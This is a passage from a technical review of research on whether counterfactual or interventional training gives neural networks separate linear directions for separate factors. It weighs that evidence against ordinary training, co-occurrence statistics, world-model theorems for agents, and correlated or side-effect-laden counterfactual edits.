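For the same reason, velocity edits to the two discs first change two separate sets of 16 numbers. The same would happen in an untrained network with the same architecture, so the separation between discs is not evidence of learning. The composition test avoids this problem because it changes two velocity components of the same disc, which share one set of 16 numbers.

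### Training on pairs without comparing them

Liu and Chen's comparison does not show whether the extra trajectories were enough or whether a loss that compares them also helps. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, address this by training two models on the same data. They save the full state of a simulation and run it forward twice with the same noise, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. The control model trains on the two runs as ordinary examples, while the paired model is also trained to predict the difference between them.

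This differs from *Causal-JEPA* (2026), which hides objects from a network during training. Hiding an object changes the network's input but not what happens in the world, so the targets still come from factual data.

In tests on images, Resani and Shi found that the loss on differences reduced one world model's error in predicted changes to the representation by 28.4%, and its error in predicted physical effects by 13.5% on natural sequences of actions. The physical result is the better evidence because the loss directly trains the model to predict changes in the representation. On three robot-manipulation benchmarks, the loss also reduced errors by about 20% after changes to the physics. Training with the loss from scratch made ordinary predictions less accurate, but adding it to an already trained model did not.

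These gains in predicting effects do not show that each factor has its own direction. A synthetic experiment with four objects and three irrelevant variables tests structure more directly. The network stored each object and variable in its own slot and had to learn which slot an action affects first. In training, the irrelevant variables had a correlation of 0.95 with the action, and the test data reversed this correlation.

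| Training | Correct slot, out of all seven | Correct object, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Action must enter through few slots | 0% | 24.3% |
| Same, plus loss on the difference | 0% | 23.4% |
| Same, plus loss on where the change begins | 99.95% | 99.95% |

When trained with only the loss on the difference, the network always sent the action to an irrelevant variable. Even when Resani and Shi considered only the four objects, it did no better than chance. This is because a later stage can move the effect to the right object, so the network can predict the difference correctly wherever the action enters.

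The third method calculates its targets from the same pairs, by checking which slot changes immediately. The pairs therefore contained the necessary information, but the network learned the right structure only when the loss specifically targeted it. Resani and Shi also changed a setting that makes the choice of slot sharper, but did not test that change separately. In this experiment, predicting counterfactual differences was not enough to learn the right structure, even though the factors already had separate slots.

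Prediction error did not reveal the failure. The model with the lowest errors, for both ordinary predictions and effects, had no mechanism for choosing where an action enters.

### Separating outcomes instead of factors

A contrastive loss instead pushes representations apart when alternative actions have different outcomes. Todd Zhou and Daniel Zhang use such a loss in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*. They focus on futures that look alike but matter differently to an agent. For example, a push may or may not move an object behind a screen, and two corridors in a maze may look the same.

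From each starting point, their model imagines the results of 64 action sequences. The simulator supplies a label for each outcome, such as the hidden object's position or the agent's cell in the maze. For each imagined future i, the loss is

−log [ Σ over positives exp(sim(cᵢ, cⱼ)/τ) / Σ over positives and negatives exp(sim(cᵢ, cⱼ)/τ) ]

where c is a compressed version of the imagined future, sim is a measure of similarity, and τ = 0.07. Positives have the same or a similar outcome, and negatives have a different one. Zhou and Zhang choose difficult negatives, including futures that look similar but have different hidden outcomes.

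They compared the model with five others, using five random seeds for each. They also removed parts of their method one at a time:

| Model | Success at pushing | Success in the maze | Separability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest of the five others | 65.1% | 67.3% | 0.71 |
| Full method | 74.6% | 78.9% | 0.85 |
| Without lookalike negatives | 67.5% | 69.1% | 0.74 |
| Random negatives only | 68.1% | 70.6% | 0.76 |
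| Without the term that predicts outcomes | 70.8% | 73.5% | 0.80 |

In a third task, a long sequence of kitchen chores, the full method also reduced the share of failures in which the planner had chosen an overrated plan, from 18.4% to 9.7%.

The separability score measures how well the distance between the representations of two imagined futures predicts whether their outcomes differ. A score of 1 means every pair with different outcomes is farther apart than every pair with the same outcome, and 0.5 is chance. The score measures whether outcomes are separate, and a network can score 1 without separating the factors that make up those outcomes.

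Suppose there are four outcomes, one for each combination of an object's colour and direction of travel. Placing them at the corners of a square or a regular tetrahedron gives a perfect separability score. The square gives each factor a constant direction, but in the tetrahedron, changing blue to red moves the representation in one of two perpendicular directions, depending on which way the object travels.

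The contrastive loss is lower for the tetrahedron than for the square. With cosine similarity, an outcome in the square has similarities of 0, 0 and −1 to the other three, so the negatives contribute about 2 to the sum in the loss. In the tetrahedron, all three similarities are −⅓ and the negatives contribute only about 0.03. The loss applies to the compressed futures, so it doesn't necessarily impose this arrangement on the model's representation. But it gives no reason to expect colour and travel to combine additively, since it treats a negative the same way whether one factor differs or both do.

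The score is also too close to the training objective to be independent evidence. Zhou and Zhang compute it before the compression, in the representation that the planner uses, but the loss trains that representation with the same kind of outcome labels. They acknowledge this and point to the five other models, in which the score correlated strongly with success (0.94 for pushing and 0.95 in the maze). Correlations across five kinds of model suggest that the score is useful for judging planners but do not show what makes a planner succeed.

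None of the other models received the outcome labels, so the main comparison cannot separate the effect of the contrastive loss from that of the labels. Zhou and Zhang say they still need to test both a model with the labels but without the loss, and one of the other models with the labels added. Their model also took about 24 hours to train, compared with 12 for the others.

The version trained with a contrastive loss and random negatives scored only 3.0 points higher than the strongest alternative in pushing and 3.3 points higher in the maze. Choosing difficult negatives added a further 6.5 and 8.3 points. The choice of futures to compare in the loss therefore affects planning, but these scores don't measure how the representation arranges the underlying factors.

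### A representation measured in only one model

Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *CI-JEPA*, measured the representation more directly but left out the measurement needed for a comparison. They trained a network on photographs of flowers to predict the representations of hidden parts of each image, and added a loss for predicting how an edit to the image changes its representation. The edits either covered the centre of the flower, which they expected to matter for recognising the species, or tinted or blurred the background, which they expected not to matter.

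The average size of the change in the representation was as follows:

| Edit | Change |
|---|---|
| Covered centre | 4.42 |
| Tinted background | 3.48 |
| Blurred background | 2.83 |

This is the desired order, but Dutta and colleagues report these figures only for the network trained with the added loss, so there is no evidence that the loss produced or strengthened it. The original network may have responded the same way. The order may also arise because covering the centre alters an image more than blurring its background does, since they did not match the edits for strength or area.

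There is also no obvious reason for the loss to produce this pattern. It rewards accurate predictions of every change, whether the edit is to the flower or the background, and does not require one change to be larger than another. The measurements also give only the size of each change, not its direction. Two edits could move the representation by different amounts in the same direction, in which case the network would not have separated the corresponding factors.

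Dutta and colleagues compared the networks' accuracy at recognising species. A linear classifier reached 78.14% with the added loss and 77.55% without it, a difference of six of the 1,020 validation images. They did not repeat the training with other seeds, and they caution against treating the gain as statistically significant. Measuring the three edits in the original network would have been a more useful comparison.

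### Better predictions without evidence of separate factors

Several other matched comparisons found that counterfactual or interventional training improves behaviour, but did not measure how the networks represent factors. The largest differences come from Chen and colleagues, whose networks learned to predict how the outcomes of alternative actions differ. They compared these with networks of the same architecture that predicted complete future states. The test was to choose the best action for rewards that the networks had not seen in training, and the results are averages over five seeds:

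| Simulated body | Trained on differences | Trained on complete futures | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 99.98% | 25.2% | 33.3% |
| Two-jointed arm | 95.5% | 26.0% | 20% |
| Running cheetah | 64.1% | 26.9% | 20% |
| Walker | 31.3% | 29.9% | 20% |

Chen and colleagues added 64 variables that the actions could not affect and mixed them into every observation. The networks had an eight-dimensional bottleneck, so a network trained to predict everything had little capacity left for the effects of actions. Training on differences removes those 64 variables from the targets, so the advantage comes largely from discarding factors rather than representing each one separately.

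For the walker, whose body has more variables and frequent contacts with the ground, the difference between training with and without counterfactuals was too small to distinguish from noise. Chen and colleagues attribute this negative result to the eight-dimensional bottleneck, since the directions needed to represent the actions' effects can change from one state to another. If they are right, no single small set of directions in the network suited every state.

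Counterfactual prediction can also be easier because the network has less to learn about the world. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple decision problem in which an agent chooses a number a and observes a + u, where u is random noise. An ordinary world model must learn the distribution of u. A counterfactual model is given the outcome of another choice under the same noise, so it only has to add the difference between the two choices to that outcome. In six trials, counterfactual models became easier to learn than ordinary ones as the noise grew. But the counterfactual models received the observed outcome as an extra input, so better predictions do not imply a better internal representation of u.

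In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues used no counterfactual training. They trained an image-generating model on ordinary play of a game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. To predict the result of a different action, they inferred the noise behind an observed image and generated a new image from the same noise. This reduced the average error in the obstacles' pixels from 9.57 to 2.34. The residual correction in *Counterfactual World Models* also needs no counterfactual training.

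The comparison in *DoTime* (2026) is well matched but also concerns behaviour. *DoTime* trained pairs of models of equal size to predict the effects of interventions on simulated time series. One model in each pair learned from examples that included interventions, and the other learned only from observations. Across three kinds of causal structure and three seeds, the model trained with interventions always predicted the direction of the effect better. Its advantage averaged 8.9 percentage points and ranged from 4 to 14 points depending on the causal structure. The test data came from the same generator as the training data, so the result does not show that the models would handle new combinations.

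A network that has learned from interventions may not use that knowledge in every test. In *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), a language model learned causal direction from interventional data and gave the right answer in 41 of 50 cases. When the input also contained observational records, it was right in only 18 cases and reversed the direction in 19. Removing those records at test time restored much of the ability without further training. Copying activations from runs without the records into early layers had a similar effect. A comparison that tests behaviour in only one context could therefore miss an effect of the training.

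### How the studies score

The table shows how well the main comparisons meet the standard stated at the start. "Same labels" means that the models received the same kinds of supervision, apart from the counterfactual or interventional data being tested.

| Study | Matched factual model | Same labels | Runs per condition | What it compares | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Chen | Yes | Yes | 3 | Additivity in the hidden state | Joint edits, for the single-edit group |
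| Resani and Shi | Yes, and one with the same pairs | Yes | Mostly 3 | Predicted effects and where actions enter | Reversed correlations |
| Zhou and Zhang | No | No | 5 | Separation of outcomes, planning | No |
| Dutta and colleagues | For accuracy only | Yes | 1 | Accuracy | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 5 | Choice of actions | New rewards only |
| Kim and colleagues | No, because of the extra input | Yes | 6 in the decision problem | Predictions and decisions | No |
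| *DoTime* | Yes | Yes | 3 | Direction of predicted effects | No |

None of these main comparisons includes an untrained network, and only Liu and Chen compare how changes to different factors combine in a learned representation. Their study would be much more informative if they also computed the composition error for networks with random weights and tried the four-dimensional edit on the networks trained only on factual data. If the edit worked equally well on those networks, constant directions for velocity would not depend on counterfactual training.

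## The same geometry from ordinary training

There is good reason to expect constant directions in networks trained only on factual data. Theorists have proved that classification and next-word prediction produce such directions under assumptions that don't involve paired training examples. Where those assumptions hold, ordinary training is enough to explain a separable representation, even in a counterfactually trained network.

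### Many questions about the same factors

Vafidis and colleagues proved that a network must represent D factors linearly if it answers enough yes-or-no questions about them well. The network receives a series of noisy measurements of the factors, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function, and answers N questions at once. Question i asks whether

cᵢ·x > bᵢ

where x holds the true values of the factors, cᵢ is a vector of length 1 and bᵢ is a threshold. With two factors, each question draws a straight line across a plane and asks on which side of it x lies.

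Nobody tells the network x itself, but its confidence in each answer depends on how far the evidence lies from the line. An optimal network gives the answer "yes" the probability

Φ(dᵢ·√t/σ), where dᵢ = cᵢ·μ − bᵢ

Here μ is the average of the t measurements so far, σ is the size of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σ is 0.2 and the network has received four measurements. If it assigns a probability of 98% to x₁ + x₂ > 0 and 84% to x₁ − x₂ > 0, then μ is 0.2 from the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 and 0.1 from the line x₁ − x₂ = 0. Those two distances determine μ, which is (0.21, 0.07). The answers therefore contain the network's best estimate of both factors, so the internal state that produced them must contain it too.

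The argument requires at least D questions whose vectors cᵢ span all D dimensions. It also requires noise, because without noise every probability would be 0 or 1 and would show only which side of the line a point is on, not how far it is from the line.

To produce each probability, the network applies a sigmoid function to a score. This function has nearly the same shape as Φ, so the scores are roughly proportional to the distances:

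scores ≈ k(Cμ − b)

where C has the vectors cᵢ as its rows, b lists the thresholds, and k depends only on the noise and the number of measurements. Raising one factor always moves the scores along the same column of C, which gives that factor a constant direction. If there are many more questions than factors and their lines are random, the columns are also nearly orthogonal.

In the experiments, a fixed random network did the scrambling, and a recurrent network, which updates its state with each measurement, learned the tasks. For two factors, a linear readout trained on three quadrants explained 96% of the variance in the fourth, compared with 97% when trained on all four. Noise alone limits this figure to about 98%. The same architecture transferred poorly when there were fewer questions than factors, so the architecture alone does not explain the transfer. The recurrent networks needed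 many more questions than factors before the factors' directions were at right angles, whereas small transformers needed only about as many questions as factors.

Answering the questions together also mattered. When Vafidis and colleagues trained a network on two tasks but cued only one at a time, it kept a separate line of states for each task, and they could no longer decode both factors from its activity. With 24 questions, transfer remained excellent even as the correlation between the factors rose to 0.97, and dropped sharply only when the correlation was perfect.

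This training uses no counterfactual pairs, but it provides more information than training on images alone because the true factors determine every label. The guarantee of constant directions also applies to the scores. The hidden state in the experiments is one linear step before the scores, and there the theorem guarantees that the factors are decodable but not that their directions are constant or orthogonal.

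Random questions also do not distinguish the original factors from rotated ones, which is a more serious gap. In the example of discs that differ in size and brightness, the rotated factors "large and bright" and "large and dim" would also get constant, nearly orthogonal directions. The labels rule out the nonlinear mixtures in the impossibility theorem but not the rotations. A researcher will find size and brightness because those are the factors they chose to probe for.

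### Concept directions from next-word prediction

Language models learn from text without such labels. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains concept directions in these models with a simple model of text. Each text reflects a set of binary concepts, which may depend on one another. The context determines the values of some concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender. The next word, "king" or "queen", reveals the value of every concept.

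As in Park and colleagues' last-layer test, the log-odds of "king" over "queen" equal λ·(γ("king") − γ("queen")), where λ is the context's vector and γ gives a word's vector. Suppose the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, as they would be if the concepts were independent. Then the vector difference between "king" and "queen" has the same dot product with each of these context vectors as the difference between "man" and "woman" does. The two differences are therefore the same in every direction that these context vectors span.

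This result is weaker than it appears. If male and female are equally likely, all those dot products are zero, and the two differences are alike only in that neither has a component in the directions concerned. The proof also leaves out contexts that determine gender, which are the ones a gender direction is meant to represent.

Jiang and colleagues' second argument deals with those contexts. If a context settles that the ruler is male, the probability of "queen" should be zero, which the model can only approach by making λ·(γ("king") − γ("queen")) ever larger. Let this word difference be v = (a, b), and let the context vectors be (1, 1) for male and (−1, 1) for female. The loss is then

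exp(−a − b) + exp(−a + b)

Gradient descent with small steps increases a without limit and drives b to zero. The differences for "king" and "queen" and for "man" and "woman" may start out in different directions, but both end up along (1, 0). The loss would also approach zero if v grew along (2, 1), so the constant direction comes from the way gradient descent reduces the loss.

The theorem covers only contexts that determine the value of a single concept and whose vectors stay fixed during training. Another theorem covers training the context vectors too, provided all the vectors start out orthogonal and equal in length. Both theorems assume that every combination of concept values has its own word, so the vocabulary contains counterfactual pairs even though the loss never compares them.

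In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the differences for a concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97. Variety again mattered. When a model learned only about contexts that settle the first two of three concepts, the direction for the second concept changed with the value of the first, much as the direction for colour changes with travel in the network that uses u and w. Jiang and colleagues found that a model doesn't always need every possible context to avoid this change in direction.

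The simulated concepts were also nearly orthogonal whether or not they depended on one another, as long as the model had enough dimensions. Orthogonality in such a model is therefore not evidence that two concepts are causally unrelated.

### The log-posterior result

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, allow concepts with more than two values and do not require the next word to reveal them all. Let ℓ(x) be a list of log p(c given x) for every combination c of concept values, where x is the text so far. They show that the last-layer representation is approximately

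f(x) ≈ A·ℓ(x) + b

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The representation thus records how probable each combination of concepts is, up to a linear map. The result rests on these assumptions:

- The model predicts the next word perfectly.
- Enough words have vectors whose differences are linearly independent.
- The text and the next word together almost determine the concepts.
- Changing the next word does not change the probabilities of the concepts too much.

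Bayes' rule shows why this gives constant directions:

log p(c given x) = log p(c) + log p(x given c) − log p(x)

Suppose one text is nine times as likely to describe a red object as a blue one, and a second text is nine times as likely to describe a blue object as a red one, whatever the object's direction of travel. From the second text to the first, the entries for red combinations rise relative to those for blue ones by 2 log 9, or about 4.4, for both directions of travel. The matrix A maps this fixed pattern to a fixed direction. If red objects usually move right, that correlation is part of log p(c), which is the same for both texts and cancels in the difference.

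So under ideal conditions, next-word prediction can give colour its own direction even in correlated data. But the angle between the colour and travel directions depends on A, which depends on the words that tend to go with each combination of concepts.

Liu and colleagues tested one consequence on Park and colleagues' 27 concepts in several families of language models. For each concept, they compared the average difference between the words in each counterfactual pair with the weights of a probe. Each probe aligned with its own concept's difference and was nearly orthogonal to the others. The alignment is unsurprising because they trained the probes on the same pairs that gave the differences. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal anyway.

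Like Park and colleagues' theory, both accounts concern only the layer just before the output.

### Geometry copied from co-occurrence

Simple word counts can also produce clean geometry. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start from the matrix M that Nava and Wyart used for hierarchies. Each entry of M measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Karkada and colleagues assume that for words such as the months, this value depends only on how far apart the two words are in time.

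The four seasons are a small example. Let M be p for a season with itself, q for neighbouring seasons and r for opposite ones:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | p | q | r | q |
| Summer | q | p | q | r |
| Autumn | r | q | p | q |
| Winter | q | r | q | p |

Two of this matrix's eigenvectors are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue p − r. Word2vec uses the leading eigenvectors. Once we subtract what all four seasons share, these two are the leading ones if neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones. They put spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle.

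Karkada and colleagues prove that months form a circle for the same reason, that historical years form an open, rippled curve, and that a linear probe can decode a place's coordinates from its word vector. The proofs cover only word-vector models, but the predicted shapes also matched the internal representations of large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths from the statistics of musical chords.

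The seasons also show why orthogonal directions need not represent separate factors. One direction contrasts spring with autumn and the other contrasts summer with winter, but both describe a single factor, time of year. Moving from summer to winter therefore also involves moving along the spring-autumn direction.

In these models the angles themselves can come from co-occurrence, because with enough dimensions the dot product of two word vectors equals the corresponding entry of M. Suppose "red" and "blue" are equally common, as are "right" and "left", and that 90% of red objects move right and 90% of blue ones move left. The entry for "red" and "right" is then about log(0.45/0.25) = 0.6, and the entry for "red" and "left" is about log(0.05/0.25) = −1.6. This gives

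(red − blue)·(right − left) ≈ 2 × (0.6 + 1.6) = 4.4

If colour and travel were independent, the result would be zero. A right angle between these contrasts therefore reflects statistical independence in the text. It would disappear if red objects moved right more often, even if the causes of colour and motion stayed the same.

Removing the obvious correlations from the training data may not remove the geometry. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months, the months (excluding the ambiguous word "May") still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, so they still carry information about the time of year. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August".

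How strongly a network's representation reflects co-occurrence depends partly on how many dimensions it has. If a network can store only one number for colour and travel, the best one is s + t, which captures 95% of the variance when the two have a correlation of 0.9. With two numbers, it could store both. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of dependence in autoencoders. In a simulation with 12 cyclically correlated features, an autoencoder with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, but one with 12 dimensions gave each feature its own orthogonal direction. In autoencoders trained on which words appear in passages of Wikipedia, clusters of related words faded as the number of dimensions grew, but returned when training penalised large weights.

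How often words occur together also seems to affect whether a language model represents the relation between them linearly. Lee and colleagues cite work in which Merullo and others found linear structure in two language models for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive.

Not all ordinary geometry comes from correlated inputs, however. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, such as north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities tended to occur together. The network still developed a map. A linear probe explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities that it had not trained on. They then removed parts of the representation, and did the same for a network that had learned modular addition (arithmetic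 on a clock face):

| Part of the representation kept | Correct directions | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the coordinates, or the clock positions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything else | 22.4% | 3.1% |

These networks represent the coordinates because the task requires them. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a structure matches the way its features occur together, which is true of the circle of months but not the map of cities. They acknowledge that this will be harder in realistic data, where co-occurrence and the task's requirements may both shape the structure.

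Interventions alone cannot show where a structure came from, because a network can learn a structure from co-occurrence in its training data and then use it. Wurgaft and colleagues accept that training statistics shape the circle that weekdays form in language models' representations, and their edits along that circle change the models' answers in an orderly way.

### Must capable agents contain world models?

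A different argument starts from what an agent can do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, which the agent observes fully. They assume that the agent can pursue any goal made of up to n steps, and that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability P of every transition between states, with an error of at most

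√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a push moves a block with probability 0.7, and the agent must commit to one of two goals: at most k successes in 10 pushes, or more than k. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 6 or less and "at most k" when k is 7 or more. The switch between 6 and 7 gives an estimate of 0.65 for the probability, and using more pushes gives a more precise estimate.

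*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average across such bets and allows the agent to choose at random. It also covers agents that observe only part of their environment. If two histories look the same now but call for opposite bets, an agent whose memory treats them alike must lose one, so a good agent has to remember the difference. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes a similar extension and also covers less general agents.

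The argument doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat, which needs only to compare the current temperature with a set point. He adds that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

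These theorems are sometimes a reason to expect orderly internals, but they do not imply one direction per factor. Richens and colleagues recover the world model as a table of transition probabilities from the agent's choices, without looking at its activations. The network that stores colour along u or w, depending on travel, could make the same choices as one with a constant direction for colour, and would then yield the same table.

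The table also treats each state as a whole. For an object with two possible colours and two possible directions of travel, the table has four states, and we could number them in any order without affecting the theorem. The theorem doesn't require the agent to represent these states as combinations of two factors. Nayebi notes that the transition probabilities do not, in general, identify the causal relations between parts of a state at the same moment.

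He also proves that if two agents have minimal solutions to the same tasks, an invertible map turns one agent's internal states into the other's. That map can be arbitrarily complicated in general, though he says it is at most linear in modern deep networks. A linear map would preserve constant directions if one of the networks had them, but the existence of such a map would not show that either did.

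### What is left for counterfactual training to explain

Varied tasks and ordinary prediction can both produce constant directions, so finding such directions after counterfactual training is weak evidence that the counterfactuals mattered. The choice of axes is a better test. Random questions about size and brightness don't distinguish these factors from rotated combinations of them, but pairs that change only size or only brightness do. This information helps only if the loss or the architecture favors representations that use it.

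Counterfactual training may also help when factors never vary separately. If every red object in the factual data moves right, ordinary training can't show which of the two properties matters for a new task, but one edited example can. Vafidis and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage may shrink quickly once there are exceptions, since their networks handled a correlation of 0.97. An experiment could test this by varying the correlation between two factors and training networks with and without counterfactuals at each level. If counterfactual training separates factors by supplying missing combinations, its advantage should be largest at perfect correlation and small when the factors vary freely.

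In Liu and Chen's simulation of colliding discs, the horizontal and vertical velocities presumably varied fairly freely even in the factual data, so missing combinations of the two probably don't explain why the networks trained only on factual data had higher composition errors.

Counterfactual training can also teach a network what would have happened in a particular event. Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of every transition probability does not generally determine this. Researchers have to measure the benefit of learning it separately from the geometry.

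## Correlations that survive in counterfactual data

The two members of a counterfactual pair for colour differ in the object's colour but not in its direction of travel, so colour and direction should be uncorrelated within the pair. In practice, the human editors, language models and image generators that produce counterfactual data often change more than they should. If their edits to colour also change direction, they can reintroduce the correlation.

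### What a correlation of 0.9 does to a measured direction

Take the representation h = s·u + t·v again. Suppose the two colours are equally common, 95% of red objects move right and 95% of blue ones move left. The correlation between s and t is then 0.9. The average of t is 0.9 for red objects and −0.9 for blue ones, so the difference between the two colours' mean representations is

(u + 0.9v) − (−u − 0.9v) = 2u + 1.8v

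This vector is 42 degrees from u, although the network stores colour exactly along u.

A linear probe fitted by least squares avoids the error if the representation has no noise, because the few exceptions are enough to tell the two factors apart. But if each coordinate also contains independent noise of variance σ², the probe's weights are proportional to

(1 + σ² − ρ²)·u + ρσ²·v

where ρ is the correlation. For ρ = 0.9 and σ² = 1, this is 1.19u + 0.9v, which is 37 degrees from u. The probe leans towards v because travel is a second noisy clue to colour. The lean improves its accuracy as long as the correlation lasts:

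| Correlation in the test data | Probe that leans towards v | Probe along u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 84% |
| 0 | 75% | 84% |
| −0.9 | 59% | 84% |

The difference within a clean counterfactual pair is still 2u at any correlation. Noise shared by both members of the pair cancels, and other noise averages out over many pairs.

Only the method of measurement changes in this example, not the network. So a colour direction that partly aligns with the travel direction is not enough to show that a network has mixed the two factors.

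### Networks trained on correlated factors

Correlations can also change what a network learns. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 variational autoencoders. They chose the training images so that two factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, tended to rise together, and varied how closely the values followed this trend. The table gives their entanglement scores for size and viewing angle, where a higher score means the two factors are harder to separate. The spread of values around the trend is given as a fraction of the factors' range.

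| Spread around the line | Size and viewing angle | Median of the uncorrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| No correlation | 0.08 | 0.08 |

When two factors were strongly correlated, one coordinate typically followed the line along which both increased, and another followed the direction across that line. The effect was weaker on two other image datasets, where the strongest correlation raised the score from 0.11 to 0.17 on one and from 0.16 to 0.20 on the other. Standard disentanglement scores did not reveal the problem because they cover all the factors together.

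The training objective favours this mixing. These autoencoders assume that their coordinates are independent. A model with one coordinate for colour and one for travel would therefore predict that 25% of objects are red and moving left, but in the running example only 2.5% are. The product s·t is +1 in 95% of cases whatever the colour, so a model with one coordinate for s and another for s·t fits the data perfectly, even though it has no coordinate for travel. Träuble and colleagues proved more generally that if continuous factors are correlated and the model's coordinates are independent, any model that matches the data exactly is entangled. This is worse than in Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem, where the data merely fail to favour the disentangled model.

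Träuble and colleagues found two remedies. Using labels for only 100 images, they fitted a regression and replaced the two mixed coordinates with its estimates of size and viewing angle, which lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor worked better and often gave a perfect disentanglement score.

These pairs preserved the correlation. When the researchers changed an object's size, they chose the new size from those common at its viewing angle, so the change was often tiny. The pairs therefore helped by showing one factor changing alone, without supplying the missing combinations. The researchers trained on the pairs with Locatello and colleagues' method, so here too its averaging of shared coordinates may explain part of the improvement.

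Labelling every factor in every example does not solve the problem by itself. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, analysed a linear example with two factors, a training correlation of 0.8 and noisy measurements. The best predictor of each factor gave a weight of 0.81 to that factor's own measurement and 0.14 to the other's. (These weights imply a noise variance of 0.1, although the paper states 0.01.) The table gives the share of variance explained under three training objectives:

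| Objective | Correlation 0.8, as in training | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict both factors | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Also make the two parts of the representation independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Also make them independent once a factor's value is known | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Requiring full independence works badly because accurate estimates of correlated factors must be correlated. The last objective allows that correlation. Among red objects, a colour part that contains only colour and noise varies only through the noise, so it gives no information about travel. Training penalises the colour part if it also contains some information about travel, because it then varies with travel even among red objects.

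This remedy fails if a label covers several distinct kinds of example. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, give the example of recognising people's activities from sensors. "Walking" includes strolling and brisk walking, and one user may hardly ever walk briskly. Among the walking examples, the kind of walk is then still correlated with the user. A network may learn to use the user's identity to distinguish a brisk walk from a run, and fail when that user does walk briskly.

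Hu and Chen's method looks for clusters within each label and requires independence within each cluster, refining the clusters during training. They prove that putting two kinds of example in one cluster loses information if the kinds are correlated with the other factor, whereas splitting one kind across several clusters does not. On seven datasets with changed correlations or other unfamiliar test data, the method beat the best alternative by an average of 7.8% in accuracy. Counterfactual edits can also miss the variety within a label. If every edit to "red" produces scarlet, and scarlet objects in the data mostly move right, the edited examples represent only part of the label.

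*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) requires that parts of different representations can be combined into valid images, instead of requiring independence. When one to three pairs of factors were correlated in a dataset of rendered objects, one disentanglement score fell from 0.84 to about 0.80, and another stayed between 0.93 and 1.00. These scores cover all the factors, so they could miss mixing within a single correlated pair, as Träuble and colleagues found.

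### Edits that change two things

Suppose an image generator trained on the correlated data is used to turn blue objects red. If it also redraws each object's direction of travel to match how red objects usually move, the average difference within the pairs is 2u + 1.8v. This equals the difference between the class means, so pairing the images gives no improvement. If the generator redraws the direction in only a fifth of the edits, the average difference is 2u + 0.36v, which is still 10 degrees from u.

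Editing can also leave a trace, such as unnaturally smooth edges. Suppose the network encodes this trace as a vector w of length 1, at right angles to u and v. Edits from blue to red then give 2u + w, which is 27 degrees from u, and edits from red to blue give −2u + w. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves 4u, so editing in both directions removes a trace that is the same in both. It does not remove the effect of redrawn travel, because edits from red to blue then give −2u − 1.8v, and the difference between the averages still leans toward v by the same angle.

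Some side effects come from the way a generator is run. A diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in steps, often uses guidance to make the requested attributes more pronounced. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* that guidance normally strengthens all the attributes in the request, including those that should stay the same. When they used strong guidance to make a face smile, the person also looked older and had glasses added.

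Their remedy puts more guidance weight on the attributes that should change than on the others. To measure side effects, they checked how much more easily a classifier could detect attributes that should not have changed. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, this off-target measure rose by 10.7 points with ordinary guidance and by 0.6 with separate weights. Both cases used the same trained generator, so the difference came from guidance, not from correlations learned in training. The method still requires researchers to specify in advance which attributes an edit should affect.

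This type of exaggeration can tilt a direction away from v. Blue objects mostly move left, so if an edit to red also adds 0.5t·v, the average difference is 2u − 0.45v, which is 13 degrees from u on the side opposite v. Edits from red to blue give exactly the reverse vector, so editing in both directions doesn't remove the tilt.

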